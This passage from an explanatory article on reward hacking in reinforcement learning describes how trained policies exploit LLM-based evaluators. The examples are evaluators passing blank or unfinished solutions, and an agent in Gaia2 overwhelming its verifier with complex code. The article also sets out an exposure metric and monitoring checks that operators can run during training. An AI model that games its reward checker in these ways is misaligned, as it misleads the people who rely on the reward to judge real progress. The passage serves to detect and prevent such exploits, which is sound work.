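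General-Verifier writes out its reasoning before it decides. When a solution was cut off before the answer, General-Verifier sometimes supplied an answer in its own reasoning and then passed the solution. About half of the 8,000 outputs in each run were false passes, far more than in a typical run with Qwen3-30B. The static test did not detect this problem because it used short strings rather than unfinished solutions.

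In another static test, however, Zhao and colleagues found that General-Verifier passed a blank space on 66.8% of MATH questions and "Thought process:" on 55.2%, though their prompts and questions may have differed. A bad result in a static audit is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a clean result doesn't show that an evaluator is safe to train with, because training produces thousands of outputs that nobody chose in advance.

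Lyu and colleagues offer a way to improve the audit. For each kind of blind string, they calculate its exposure, the number of false passes to expect per training step:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs of this kind × pass rate

In the 36 main runs, which had 256 outputs per step, no string with an exposure below 1.92 became common in the policy's outputs within 300 steps. A string that the evaluator passes 60% of the time has to make up about 1.25% of outputs to reach an exposure of 1.92. In all 12 runs where the policy exploited the evaluator, the first string it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That string had the highest pass rate in only six of those runs.

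This explains why a high pass rate doesn't always lead to a collapse. Before Lyu and colleagues planted any strings, their policy produced the 14 kinds on their list in only 19 of 174,760 outputs. Runs without planted strings showed no exploitation. That is reassuring about those 14 kinds over 300 steps, but it is little evidence about unfinished solutions or a policy that starts producing shorter outputs for another reason.

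An operator can apply the same idea without a fixed list by sampling a few thousand outputs from the policy before training and sending the evaluator those with no answer, including any cut off by the length limit. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples, about 5% of what one of their runs generates. Testing the evaluator this way would probably have exposed General-Verifier's weakness if the starting policy already left some solutions unfinished.

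### Larger policies, other tasks and runs that went well

Li and colleagues also trained a larger 7B policy on MATH with the original Qwen3-30B evaluator. Its three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false passes. None reached the threshold for a collapse, and 85% of all passes were correct. They conclude that the larger policy exploits the evaluator less. But their median of 164 is close to the small policy's 168, so the main difference may be the absence of extreme runs, and three runs are too few to rule those out.

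*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, reports a case outside mathematics. Its verifier compares an agent's actions with a reference set of correct actions, partly by using a language model. When this verifier supplied the training reward, an agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its actions on search tasks. The code overwhelmed the language model, which then passed wrong actions. Adding a general check on style stopped the exploit. The exploit resembles a blind submission, although it used long blocks of code rather than an empty string.

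Training with an imperfect evaluator can also improve a model's true performance. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a policy against several faulty checkers while an exact checker scored every output. With a language model as the training checker, the true score on new problems rose from 0.731 to 0.865 in 150 steps. Training on the exact checker gave an average of 0.871, only slightly higher. The language model checker judged the steps of a process instead of matching an answer to a reference.

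*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues more generally that training tolerates errors in the reward. It includes no dedicated test for reward hacking, so it doesn't contradict the collapses above.

The controlled evidence on blind outputs is still narrow. Zhao, Li and Lyu and their colleagues trained only Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Li and colleagues used only GRPO and mathematics questions, and they compared the original and retrained evaluators using only the smallest policy. Leading developers train much larger models, which solve more questions and probably produce fewer empty outputs at the start. But these developers may also train for longer and on harder questions, which would give a rare blind output more chances to receive a large advantage.

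### What to watch during a run

The reward is a poor warning sign because it rises whether the policy improves or exploits the evaluator. Operators need measurements that don't depend on the evaluator's verdict.

Output length is the easiest of these to monitor, but the average can barely change when there is a problem. If 10% of outputs are empty and the rest stay at 100 words, the average falls only to 90. Better measures are the share of outputs that are very short and the share that match the most common output. The checks also have to be frequent, since the MATH run described above went from coherent solutions to empty strings in about 20 steps.

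Responses can also get longer. In legal and financial training tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* found that average response length grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, near the 5,000-token limit. By the end, the limit cut off 35% to 96% of responses, depending on the run. This happened with every training evaluator, so it wasn't evidence of an exploit. But a response that hits the limit may contain no final answer, and General-Verifier passed many such responses.

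The most useful warning sign is a gap between the reward and an independent check. For mathematics, a rule-based checker that has no influence on the reward works well. Lyu and colleagues used one that agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses.

Where rules don't work, a person can read a random sample of outputs that passed. A sample of 50 will almost certainly include a false pass if 10% of passes are false, but has about a 36% chance of including none if only 2% are.

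The independent check should continue throughout the run because early progress can reverse. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a weak evaluator improved on an outside medical benchmark until step 200, then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A policy trained with a stronger evaluator kept improving to the end. The evaluators in that study graded against lists of criteria rather than reference answers, but the same check applies to both.

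Operators can also plant blank submissions among the outputs sent to the evaluator and exclude the resulting verdicts from training. If a blank passes, the evaluator is vulnerable under the exact prompt and settings of the run. But the pass rate on blanks should stay roughly constant if the evaluator and questions don't change, so it won't show what the policy is learning. To track that, operators can run counterfactual evaluation on recent outputs that passed and watch for a rise in the share that pass again.

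If these checks reveal an exploit, the operator should stop the run and return to a checkpoint from before the exploit began, since a policy that has stopped answering may never recover. The evaluator then needs a repair that does more than ban one string. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of blind string by rule and repeated four runs, the policy exploited another kind in all four.
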